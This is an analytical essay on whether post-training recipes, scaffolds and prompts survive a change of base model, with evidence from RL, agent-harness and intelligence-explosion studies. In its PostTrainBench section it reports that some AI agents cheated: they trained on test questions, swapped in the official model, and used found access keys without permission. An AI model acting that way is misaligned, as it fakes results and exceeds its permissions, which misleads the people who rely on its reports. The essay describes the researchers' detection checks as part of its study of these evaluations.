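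That drift helped Qwen2.5-Math. The model often reasons by writing Python code, even when it can't run it, and its answers are more often correct when it reasons this way. The share of responses with such code rose from 65% to more than 90% during training. The same drift doesn't help models that lack this habit or whose code doesn't improve their answers.

Memorisation may explain part of the result. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of them word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B completed fewer than 4%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

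Differences between base models also matter when the rewards are sound. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) applied the same RL training to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 8 can make 34 as 8 × 5 − 3 × 2. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

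Before any RL, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failed attempts, while Llama rarely did. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits and two others, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. After the same RL, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well, which suggests that Llama had lacked the habits rather than the arithmetic.

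*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changed the base model earlier in the process, during mid-training. In RL on mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B had tended to write increasingly long, repetitive responses. The researchers first mid-trained it on 200 billion tokens, mostly high-quality mathematical text, then on 20 billion tokens with more worked reasoning. After RL, the resulting model performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. This used more than twice as many tokens as Olmo 3's whole mid-training stage, so making a recipe work on a base model it doesn't suit can take much more compute than rerunning the recipe.

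If a new RL method has been tested only on Qwen2.5, the measured gain may reflect a property of that model rather than the method. Testing on a second model family is a useful check. So is a training run with random rewards, which takes about as much compute as the real run and shows how much of the gain does not depend on the grader.

A developer's next base model is likely to resemble its predecessor more than Llama resembles Qwen, because the developer can reuse much of the same mid-training data. Mid-training is therefore part of the recipe too. If the developer changes the mid-training mixture and its old RL stops working, the new mixture may be the cause.

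### How much data a better base needs

A more capable successor might need less of the old data than its predecessor did. Marosi and Antal (2026) tested this idea on single skills in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They withheld the training data for one skill while the models progressed on everything else, then restored it and counted the tokens each model needed to catch up.

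A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on only 3% of the usual amount of text containing Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on all the data. After the Rust text was restored, the first model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the Rust tokens the other model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

The saving grows as the model improves in general. Suppose a developer wants a model to reach a score of t on the withheld skill. Let p be the score of a model of the same size that never missed the data and predicts other text equally well. When p is at least t, the cost roughly follows

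*cost ≈ 10^(−0.53 + 0.97x), where x = log(t/(1 − t)) − log(p/(1 − p))*

Log is the natural logarithm, and the formula gives the tokens needed as a share of those a model of the same size needs when trained from scratch. For a target of 60%, this share is about 30% when p is 60%, 3.3% when p is 80%, and 0.5% when p is 90%. The formula pools results from chess, molecular formulas and web text. The share fell more slowly for molecular formulas than for the other two.

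A control experiment suggests that the models had learned something relevant to the withheld skill, and had not merely become faster learners. The researchers withheld the capitals of countries from a 7-billion-parameter model. A scrambled list of capitals then took 12 times as many tokens to learn as the true list when training started from the model's last checkpoint, but only 1.3 times as many when it started from scratch. The model had apparently learned much of the connection between countries and their capitals from text that never trained it to predict the capital's name.

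The study also found that chess models that had never learned to respond to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had learned and then lost it. A successor made by training the old model further may therefore need far fewer tokens to recover a weakened skill than a newly pretrained model would need to acquire it.

If post-training works the same way, a better base should need only a fraction of the old demonstrations, but extending the result that far is risky. The largest models had 7 billion parameters, and the skills were narrow, such as closing a bracket or getting a king out of check. Full post-training teaches many skills at once, and some of them, such as finishing a day-long software project, can't be measured with a simple next-token score. The researchers also compared stages of the same training runs, not separate generations of model. They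 measured the training required in tokens of existing text, while much of the work in RL is generating and grading new attempts.

The last part of a skill can also take more training to learn than the first. When the Rust text was added back to the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote code that compiled 18% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained on all the data. After further training equal to 13% of its original tokens, its rate was 37% and the other model's was 41%. Training on one kind of case also didn't always improve similar ones. After a small chess model was trained on replies to checks by knights, the probability it gave to legal moves in those positions rose from 0.57 to 0.90. In positions where the only legal reply was to block the check, it fell from 0.39 to 0.35.

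### Compute, tuning and staff time

Developers have so far used any such savings for more ambitious post-training. DeepSeek, for example, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 took 2.79 million GPU-hours to train, of which post-training took 5,000, or 0.2%. For V3.2, a year later, it reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 and now runs Trillium Labs, expects the resources required for complete post-training at the frontier to exclude many researchers. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compares it with pretraining at the start of 2023, which was becoming too resource-intensive to be within reach.

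Rerunning only the SFT stage can still be cheap. The Rufus-Air team made three passes over 44.5 billion tokens, which takes about 10²² arithmetic operations by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token. At 30% of the hardware's peak speed, that is roughly 9,000 GPU-hours, or $18,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The actual cost may be higher, since mixture-of-experts models often use the hardware less efficiently. The team ran this stage on 512 GPUs and its RL stages on 64 to 256.

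Tuning multiplies these costs. A developer can do some of it on small models, but the settings found there don't always work on larger ones. Marosi and Antal set up some of their networks in a way that lets one learning rate work at many sizes. Their web-text models didn't use this setup, and for those they chose a learning rate eight times lower at 7 billion parameters than at 300 million.

Staff time is the hardest cost to see from outside, and AI assistance is changing it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those who worked with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because the pilot compared two AI assistants, the gain over working without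 one could be larger. Speeding up a script is one small part of adapting a recipe to a new base.

No frontier developer appears to have published measurements of how much post-training it redoes for a new base model, or how much staff time that takes. Developers' reports describe the work only in outline. DeepSeek, for example, kept its general method for V4 but trained the specialist models again.

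### Agents that do the post-training

If AI agents could adapt a recipe to a new base by themselves, the work would take much less staff time. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a related task. Each agent got a small base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, but no recipe, starter code or training data. The study paired each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

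The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent when the study appeared in March 2026. The last column gives the share of the gain recovered, measured against the official post-trained versions of the same models.

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained by the agent | Official version | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling functions) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
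| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36% |

Much of the gain came from getting the models to answer in the right form. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so the agent had mostly taught the models to pick an option. Without further training, the base models averaged 18.1 when given a few worked examples in their prompts. The agents did best on function calling because it depends heavily on an exact format, and some beat the developers' own versions of the models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma 3 4B to 89%, while Google's version scored 67%. However, Google had trained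 its version for many tasks, and the agent trained for only one.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 was training Gemma 3 4B to program and began with about 203,000 examples. Training timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training, then lost more time to a missing configuration file that this model family requires. The trained model scored 37.3%, up from zero. The whole run took more than nine hours and cost $4.62 in agent fees. A team with a working recipe could have told the agent how much data to use, but perhaps not that it needed the file.

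Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions, submitting the official model in place of their own, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. The researchers used another model to detect forbidden training data and model swaps, and gave any run with either the untrained base model's score. A developer that let agents rerun its post-training would need similar checks, because a swapped or contaminated model can look like a very successful transfer.

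The rankings have changed since March, and the changes don't match the models' general ability. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that GLM-5.2 took first place, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, while the generally stronger Claude Fable and GPT-5.5 did poorly for reasons he could not explain.

PostTrainBench is harder than the job a developer would give its agents in that the benchmark's agents had to invent a recipe with very little compute, while a developer's agents would start from tested code and a full dataset. It is easier in that the benchmark's agents had to improve only one score at a time, while a developer needs one model that does everything well.

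OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which is closer to real development work, estimates how often the company's own agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so compute costs offset some of the saving in staff time.

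The results by type of task are more useful for judging a rerun. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, which is a large part of repeating a known recipe. They succeeded only 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models. RL uses that code to generate attempts, and a new architecture often needs new versions of it. Agents like these would therefore save more staff time when the successor keeps the old architecture.

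## Scaffolds and prompts

A developer can attach an old scaffold to a new model almost immediately because the two only exchange text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the makers of the coding agent Devin, who were putting the new model into their scaffold on launch day. But a scaffold that still runs may no longer help. Some parts of a scaffold provide what training cannot, such as access to a customer's files. Others compensate for a weakness in the old model that the new one may not have.

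### Sorting the parts of a coding agent

Besides passing prompts and tool requests back and forth, Claude Code replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation gets too long. It also has a mode in which the model writes a plan before it changes any code.

| Part | What it provides | Likely effect of a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Access to files and a command line | Information and actions from outside the model | Still needed in some form |
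| Conversation history | A record of the work so far | Still needed |
| Permission checks | The user's control over what the agent may do | Still needed |
| Special tools for editing files | An easier way to make an edit than a raw command | Less useful as the model gets better at commands |
| Planning mode | Structure for a long task | Less useful once the model plans unprompted |
| Summaries of old conversation | Space in a limited input | Less useful if the new model accepts longer inputs |

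Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, removed some of these parts. With the full Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 passed 35 or 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its score stayed within one task of that without the file-editing tools, without the command line, and with a version of Claude Code from a year earlier. The model can change files with either the editing tools or the command line, so it may still need one of them. But a year of work on the scaffold seems to have added little for this model on these tasks. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness. Over those releases, token use on a fixed model nearly doubled without a significant gain in score.

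Parts of a scaffold that no longer help still cost money. Claude Code's system prompt and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, which it resends at every step. Those of mini-SWE-agent, a script of about 100 lines whose only tool is a command line, take up 800. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, an open-source rival, but the difference in the number of tasks solved was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the extra cost arises because Claude Code also keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation.

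Developers rarely publish what they have removed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists one case from Vercel, a web-hosting company, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. The model stayed the same, so the case shows that extra tools can lower an agent's success rate, but not that a newer model needs fewer tools.

### Compute-equivalent gain

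Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to measure these techniques on a common scale in 2023, when most of them were new. Their paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorts what it calls post-training enhancements into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better fine-tuning data. Scaffolding there means programs that structure a model's reasoning or pass work between copies of it, which is narrower than the meaning used here.

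Their scale, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), compares two amounts of training compute. C is the compute used to train the model that receives the enhancement, and C′ is the estimated compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without it.

*CEG = C′ / C*

Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The table gives one example of each kind.

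| Technique | Kind | CEG | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each use (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Prompting | Over 9 | None | 10 |
| LATS, a coding agent | Scaffolding | Over 10 | None | About 80 |
| Scoring 100 solutions and submitting the best | Solution choice | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | Data | About 10 | 2.5% | 1 |

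Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training. The researchers ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. A gain equivalent to 20 times the training compute on one benchmark also doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute.

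A CEG is also specific to the model it was measured on. If the next model has already learned to do what the enhancement made the old one do, adding the enhancement doesn't change its score, and the CEG falls to 1. This has happened to several of the techniques. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are trained to work step by step without being prompted to. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, which Davidson and colleagues counted as an enhancement, is now an ordinary part of SFT. Models also learn to use tools during training, but they still need the tools themselves, such as a search engine. Choosing among 100 solutions still requires generating all 100.

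Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, measured one case of absorption. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model solved 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, and 48.2% when prompted to write a plan first. They then fine-tuned it on 576 successful attempts from another model, all of which began with a plan. The fine-tuned model solved 52.8% without the planning prompt and 55.8% with it, so the prompt's contribution fell from 5.4 points to 3.0. A version trained only on the planning part of the attempts did slightly worse with the prompt than without it.

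### The same scaffold on a newer model

If scaffolds mostly make up for a model's weaknesses, the same scaffold should add less to a stronger model. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands, a much larger scaffold than the baseline, mini-SWE-agent, added 13.6 points over it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 for its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The newer model had less room to improve, but that explains only some of the drop, because OpenHands closed 29% of the distance to a perfect score for the older model and 16% for the newer one.

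In tests on SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. The gains were less regular across DeepSeek's models. OpenCode did little for R1, helped V3 and V3.1 more, and added only 0.6 points to V4-Pro. Perhaps an elaborate scaffold helps models of middling strength most, because weaker models can't make use of it and stronger ones don't need it.

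The trend reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a whole program from scratch. Weaker models got no consistent benefit from OpenCode, while Qwen3.7-Max gained 8.8 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 7.3. A developer who judged a scaffold obsolete from bug-fixing scores could therefore discard one that helps the new model with larger tasks.

Hu and colleagues also added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. On ProgramBench, file tools raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.6 points, and helper agents for jobs such as comparing the new program with the original raised it by 5.9. Summarising old conversation lowered it by 4.9, probably because the summaries dropped requirements the model needed later. In one task, the minimal agent ran the original program 133 times to see how it behaved, then passed 25% of the tests. With all the parts added, it ran the program 43 times and passed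 68%. A later model could learn what to check, so these gains may not last either.

All the models in that study ran with reasoning switched off, which may exaggerate the value of an elaborate scaffold. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in a smaller Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. This is consistent with the larger scaffolds partly substituting for reasoning, though the 11-point drop amounts to only five tasks.

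Small differences like these are hard to trust because an agent's score varies from run to run. Liu and Han cite ten runs of one unchanged setup whose scores differed by up to 6 points. In their own study, they ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered a median of 13% of results, the same as rerunning an unchanged harness, while changing the model altered 26%.

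One pair of models in the study was a real succession, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Of the three harnesses, OpenCode passed the fewest of the 45 tasks with the old model (19) and the most with the new one (27 in each of two runs). A developer who chose a harness by testing the old model would therefore have ruled out the one that did best with the new model. On 445 easier tasks, however, the three harnesses were within 2 points of each other with the new model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested the same two models on compliance with banking rules and found that the choice of harness made a significant difference with the old model but not with the new one, although the evidence that models differ in how much the harness affects them was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

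Other comparisons report much larger effects. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study in which changing the scaffold shifted a model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Gaps of this size may often come from faults in how the scaffold connects to the model or the benchmark. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full one. In their own data, Qwen3.8-27B lost 8 to 9 points in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. A developer that moves a scaffold to a new model should check for such faults before redesigning anything.

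### Scaffolds that agents design for themselves

AI agents can do some of the redesigning. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with a simple coding agent that had a command line and a basic editing tool. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, had it read records of its own failures, and let it propose and write one change to its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%, with the same underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It now replaced particular strings instead of whole files, and it made several attempts and had a model choose the best.

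The researchers then tested other models in both the starting agent and the evolved one. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 23.0% in the starting agent and 33.0% in the evolved one, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more from the evolved scaffold than the model used to evolve it did.

That result looks less impressive beside the leaderboard figures that Hu and colleagues collected, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line script. The starting agent must have suited the model very badly, and switching to that script would probably have produced most of the 40-point gain. The evolved scaffold scored only about 7 points higher than the script, and the two scores come from different sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a fresh search for either new model, so it is unknown how much of the gain from a fresh search the reused scaffold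 recovered. A fresh search would have been slow, since one run took about two weeks.

Later systems change how the search works. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are, while Live-SWE-Agent builds its own tools during a task. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the system can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, which the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers had fixed by hand. Live-SWE-Agent's approach is the most interesting for a developer about to change models, because each new model would make tools suited to it and the developer would have less to carry over.

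### One benchmark, two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest moves instead of dropping them, as it does when training its models.

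ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now reports results for both a standard setup and one adapted to each developer's models. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results for GPT-6 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapted setup in November 2026. With the standard setup, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

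| Model | Standard setup (%) | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The first two rows aren't directly comparable because OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, while ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on games it keeps mostly private. Even so, setup still matters a great deal for one of the strongest models available. The standard setup doesn't include a record of the model's own thinking, which no model can carry in its weights from one move to the next.

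Stronger models can partly work around the loss. The standard setup lets a model keep notes, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense. More reasoning also helped. The model's score on the standard setup ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned, while its score on the adapted setup never fell below 96.7%. An old scaffold that discards reasoning would therefore have hidden much of the new model's ability and made it seem to need more reasoning time.

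### When the model depends on the scaffold

OpenAI's models did better with the kind of history they had seen in training, which suggests that a model can come to rely on its scaffold. Thangarajah and colleagues tested this with two open models that other teams had fine-tuned on attempts recorded in OpenHands. They compared each model with the one it had started from in four scaffolds, using some OpenHands scores that other teams had reported.

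| Scaffold | Nebius model, before and after fine-tuning (%) | Gain (points) | SWE-Lego model, before and after fine-tuning (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (used in training) | 25.2, 49.7 | 24.5 | 29.0, 52.6 | 23.6 |
| Claude Code | 26.8, 46.0 | 19.2 | 23.2, 44.2 | 21.0 |
| OpenCode | 27.6, 35.8 | 8.2 | 18.4, 8.4 | −10.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0, 20.4 | 6.4 | 8.0, 37.6 | 29.6 |

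The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands and kept only about a quarter of its gain from fine-tuning. The SWE-Lego model also scored lower in mini-SWE-agent, but its gain was larger there because its starting model had done so badly in that scaffold. In OpenCode, the SWE-Lego model's score collapsed because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, so most attempts contained no usable action. Translating the format would probably recover much of the loss without retraining.

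Training in one scaffold can also help in others. Thangarajah and colleagues trained their Qwen model on plans only in Claude Code. Without the planning prompt, it gained 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. The OpenCode gain is eight tasks out of 500, well within the variation between runs, so the safest reading is that the training did no harm in other scaffolds and helped a little. The model also did slightly better in a newer release of Claude Code than in the release used for training.

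Leading commercial models show little sign of the problem in coding. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Anthropic's own Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better in DeepSeek's own harness than in the other three. Large developers may train their models in many scaffolds, which is easier when RL environments let them replace the harness. Varied training alone isn't always enough, though. Another open model, Nex-N1, learned from attempts in several formats and solved about 50% of tasks in both OpenHands and Claude Code, but only 26% in OpenCode and 16% in mini-SWE-agent.

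OpenAI released a new version of its Codex harness alongside GPT-6 Astra, and reports that the pair finished web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol had in the existing product. It doesn't say how much of the speedup came from the model and how much from the harness. Devin's makers, who had not trained GPT-6 Astra, reported their best results yet on an internal testing benchmark the day they added it to Devin.

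## Whether reusable improvements add up to lasting software progress

A developer changes base models again and again, so a modest loss at each change can add up to a large one. An illustrative model shows how quickly. Suppose each generation of post-training adds a gain g, and a share c of everything gained so far survives each change of base. After n generations, the total is

*g + gc + gc² + … + gcⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − cⁿ) / (1 − c)*

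If everything survives, c is 1 and the total is simply n times g. The table uses g = 1.

| Share surviving each change (c) | Total after 5 generations | Total after 10 generations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 10 | None |
| 80% | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A developer that keeps 80% of its accumulated gains at each change of base model can never accumulate more than five generations' worth, unless its new gains get larger.

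An average value of c can be misleading, though. Suppose half of every gain comes from assets that survive completely, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and half from assets that don't survive at all, such as weight changes moved to an unrelated base. The average share is 50%, but the total after ten generations is 5.5, rather than the 2.0 it would be if every asset kept half its value each generation, and it keeps rising. Over many generations, the most durable assets supply nearly all of the total.

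The share c must also count an ability as surviving regardless of how the new model acquired it. If a successor plans its work without the scaffold that made its predecessor plan, the developer no longer needs the scaffold but still has the planning ability.

### Losing a gain and paying to get it back

In the model, a lost gain is permanent. In practice, a developer that has kept its data, environments and recipe can often rerun the training, and then it loses time and compute rather than capability.

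Suppose each generation needs 12 months of new work, and no gains survive a change of base model. If the developer can restore all its old gains in one month by rerunning its existing data and methods, five generations of gains take 64 months, compared with 60 if nothing had to be restored. If restoring them takes six months each time, the total is 84 months. If recreating every old gain takes as long as it did the first time, the second generation takes 24 months, the third takes 36, and all five take 180.

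Olmo 3 is close to the low end of this range because rerunning its post-training would take days rather than months. Frontier developers do far more post-training, so their reruns probably require more resources.

In this model, progress grows only at a steady rate even if each generation keeps every improvement made to earlier ones. It accelerates only if each generation also adds more than the last or takes less time to arrive, so reusable improvements alone would not produce a software intelligence explosion.

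### How long retraining would delay an explosion

The usual argument for a software intelligence explosion is that AI systems able to do all AI research would improve AI software, and the improved systems would then do the research better. One objection is that each new generation needs training, which took about three months for a leading model in early 2025. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the 2023 study of compute-equivalent gain, estimated the delay from retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

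In this analysis, software doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Davidson's median guess is that, after full automation, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

For the pace of the whole cycle to double, the time it takes to train a model must also halve. A developer can halve it by using one more software doubling to shorten the training run instead of making the model more capable. A doubling of pace that would otherwise take five software doublings therefore takes six, so acceleration takes roughly 20% longer. In an extreme case where the pace would otherwise double with every software doubling, retraining raises the number needed from one to two, so retraining slows the fastest intelligence explosions most.

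This count assumes that research and training alternate, although they actually overlap. It also assumes that a developer can shorten a training run by spreading it over enough chips, and that runs get gradually shorter in the years before full automation.

Davidson's second estimate drops that last assumption. In this toy model, a developer has just finished a 100-day training run and suddenly has a system that can automate AI research. It uses half its compute to find better algorithms and half for further training. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency goes to infinity in the equations. Real progress would reach a limit before then, so the comparison between columns matters more than the number of months.

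| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining (months) | Retraining, first run of 100 days (months) | Retraining, first run of 30 days (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining roughly triples the time when the first run takes 100 days and doubles it when that run takes 30 days. These delays are much longer than the 20% delay in the first estimate because training is still slow when the explosion begins.

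Retraining in the toy model is continuous and cumulative, according to *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). This assumption favors the developer in an important way. The original 10²⁹ operations of training still count in full, so c, as defined above, is 1. After 100 days, further training has raised the effective total to 2.5 × 10²⁹. This describes a developer who keeps training one model, and it fits a newly pretrained successor poorly. Ege Erdil of Mechanize has made a version in which each model starts from scratch.

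Starting over each time doesn't necessarily rule out an explosion. If each training run takes a fraction k of the time of the one before, the total time for any number of runs stays below T/(1 − k), where T is the length of the first run, by the same kind of sum as in the accumulation model. With a first run of two months, Eth and Davidson get a limit of 20 months when k is 0.9 and 8 months when k is 0.75. But a developer has to use some of its efficiency gains to keep k below 1, and it may not have enough to both shorten training and improve its models.

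### If the developer has to redo its post-training

Davidson left post-training gains out of the retraining estimates but expected they could speed up an intelligence explosion. Better prompts, tool use and perhaps fine-tuning can improve a system immediately, without a long training run. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers facing slow training would put more effort into scaffolds, prompts and short fine-tuning.

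The case that reusable improvements add up to lasting progress is most convincing while the base model stays the same. If Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI built 18 months of models on GPT-4o's base, a developer can add post-training gains for a long time before paying to transfer them to a new base. It can also wait to transfer them until a new base is good enough to justify the cost.

When the base model changes, redoing post-training adds a third step to Davidson's cycle, after research and pretraining. If this step is mostly computation and improvements in training efficiency apply to it too, the sixth doubling would shorten it along with pretraining, and the number of doublings would stay at six. If post-training needed separate efficiency improvements, the number might rise to seven, but neither number would stop acceleration.

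Work that better software can't shorten is a bigger problem. Suppose a cycle takes 12 months, including one month of such work. That month is 8% of the cycle at first, but almost half of it once everything else runs ten times as fast and the cycle takes 2.1 months. Since the cycle can never take less than one month, it can become at most 12 times as fast.

Post-training work that may be slow to redo on a new base model includes biological experiments used as graders, live tests with users, and judgements from human experts. However, an AI system doesn't need to know biology or please users to improve AI software. A developer could first restore coding and research skills, most of which have quick automatic graders. Having to redo some of the post-training would then delay a broadly useful product more than it would delay the next round of research.

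### When new techniques make old data less relevant

The estimates so far assume that old assets still teach the right things. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Davidson, September 2026) examines what happens when they don't.

The argument starts when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Davidson expects those systems to be fast and numerous but still worse than people at learning from a few examples. They would compensate by having trained on millions of posts about current methods, billions of lines of code, and environments that developers had built over years.

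If AI systems then invent something as important as the transformer, there will be no existing tutorials, discussions or programs about it to train on. Today's models learned about transformers from a huge variety of such material, so adding the systems' own paper on the new idea to the next model's training data would help only a little. New programming languages and new ways of organising research would also lack training material, and would make environments based on the old ways less useful. Davidson calls this the paradigm tax. A developer can deal with this problem by generating many varied examples of the new technique, or by improving how models learn, but either takes effort that could have gone into further progress.

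Davidson describes a second slowdown. Developers now improve their data largely by using existing human skill. For example, they pay former bankers to build financial models or turn real software into environments. Once models surpass the best humans, the models have to construct better examples themselves, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer. Davidson considers this harder but feasible, because a difficult problem is often easier to set and check than to solve. Data in some fields is already close to the level of top experts, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

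Davidson thinks neither problem would stop acceleration, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose successive steps would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. Making each 50% longer gives 18, 12 and 8 months, so each step is still a third shorter than the one before. Davidson would be surprised if such problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

The conclusion depends on each step being slowed by the same proportion. If the steps instead took 1.2, 1.8 and 2.7 times as long, because each technique was further from anything humans had written about, each would take 14.4 months and there would be no acceleration. Davidson expects the slowdown to disappear eventually, once models learn well enough to master new ideas without a large body of human writing.

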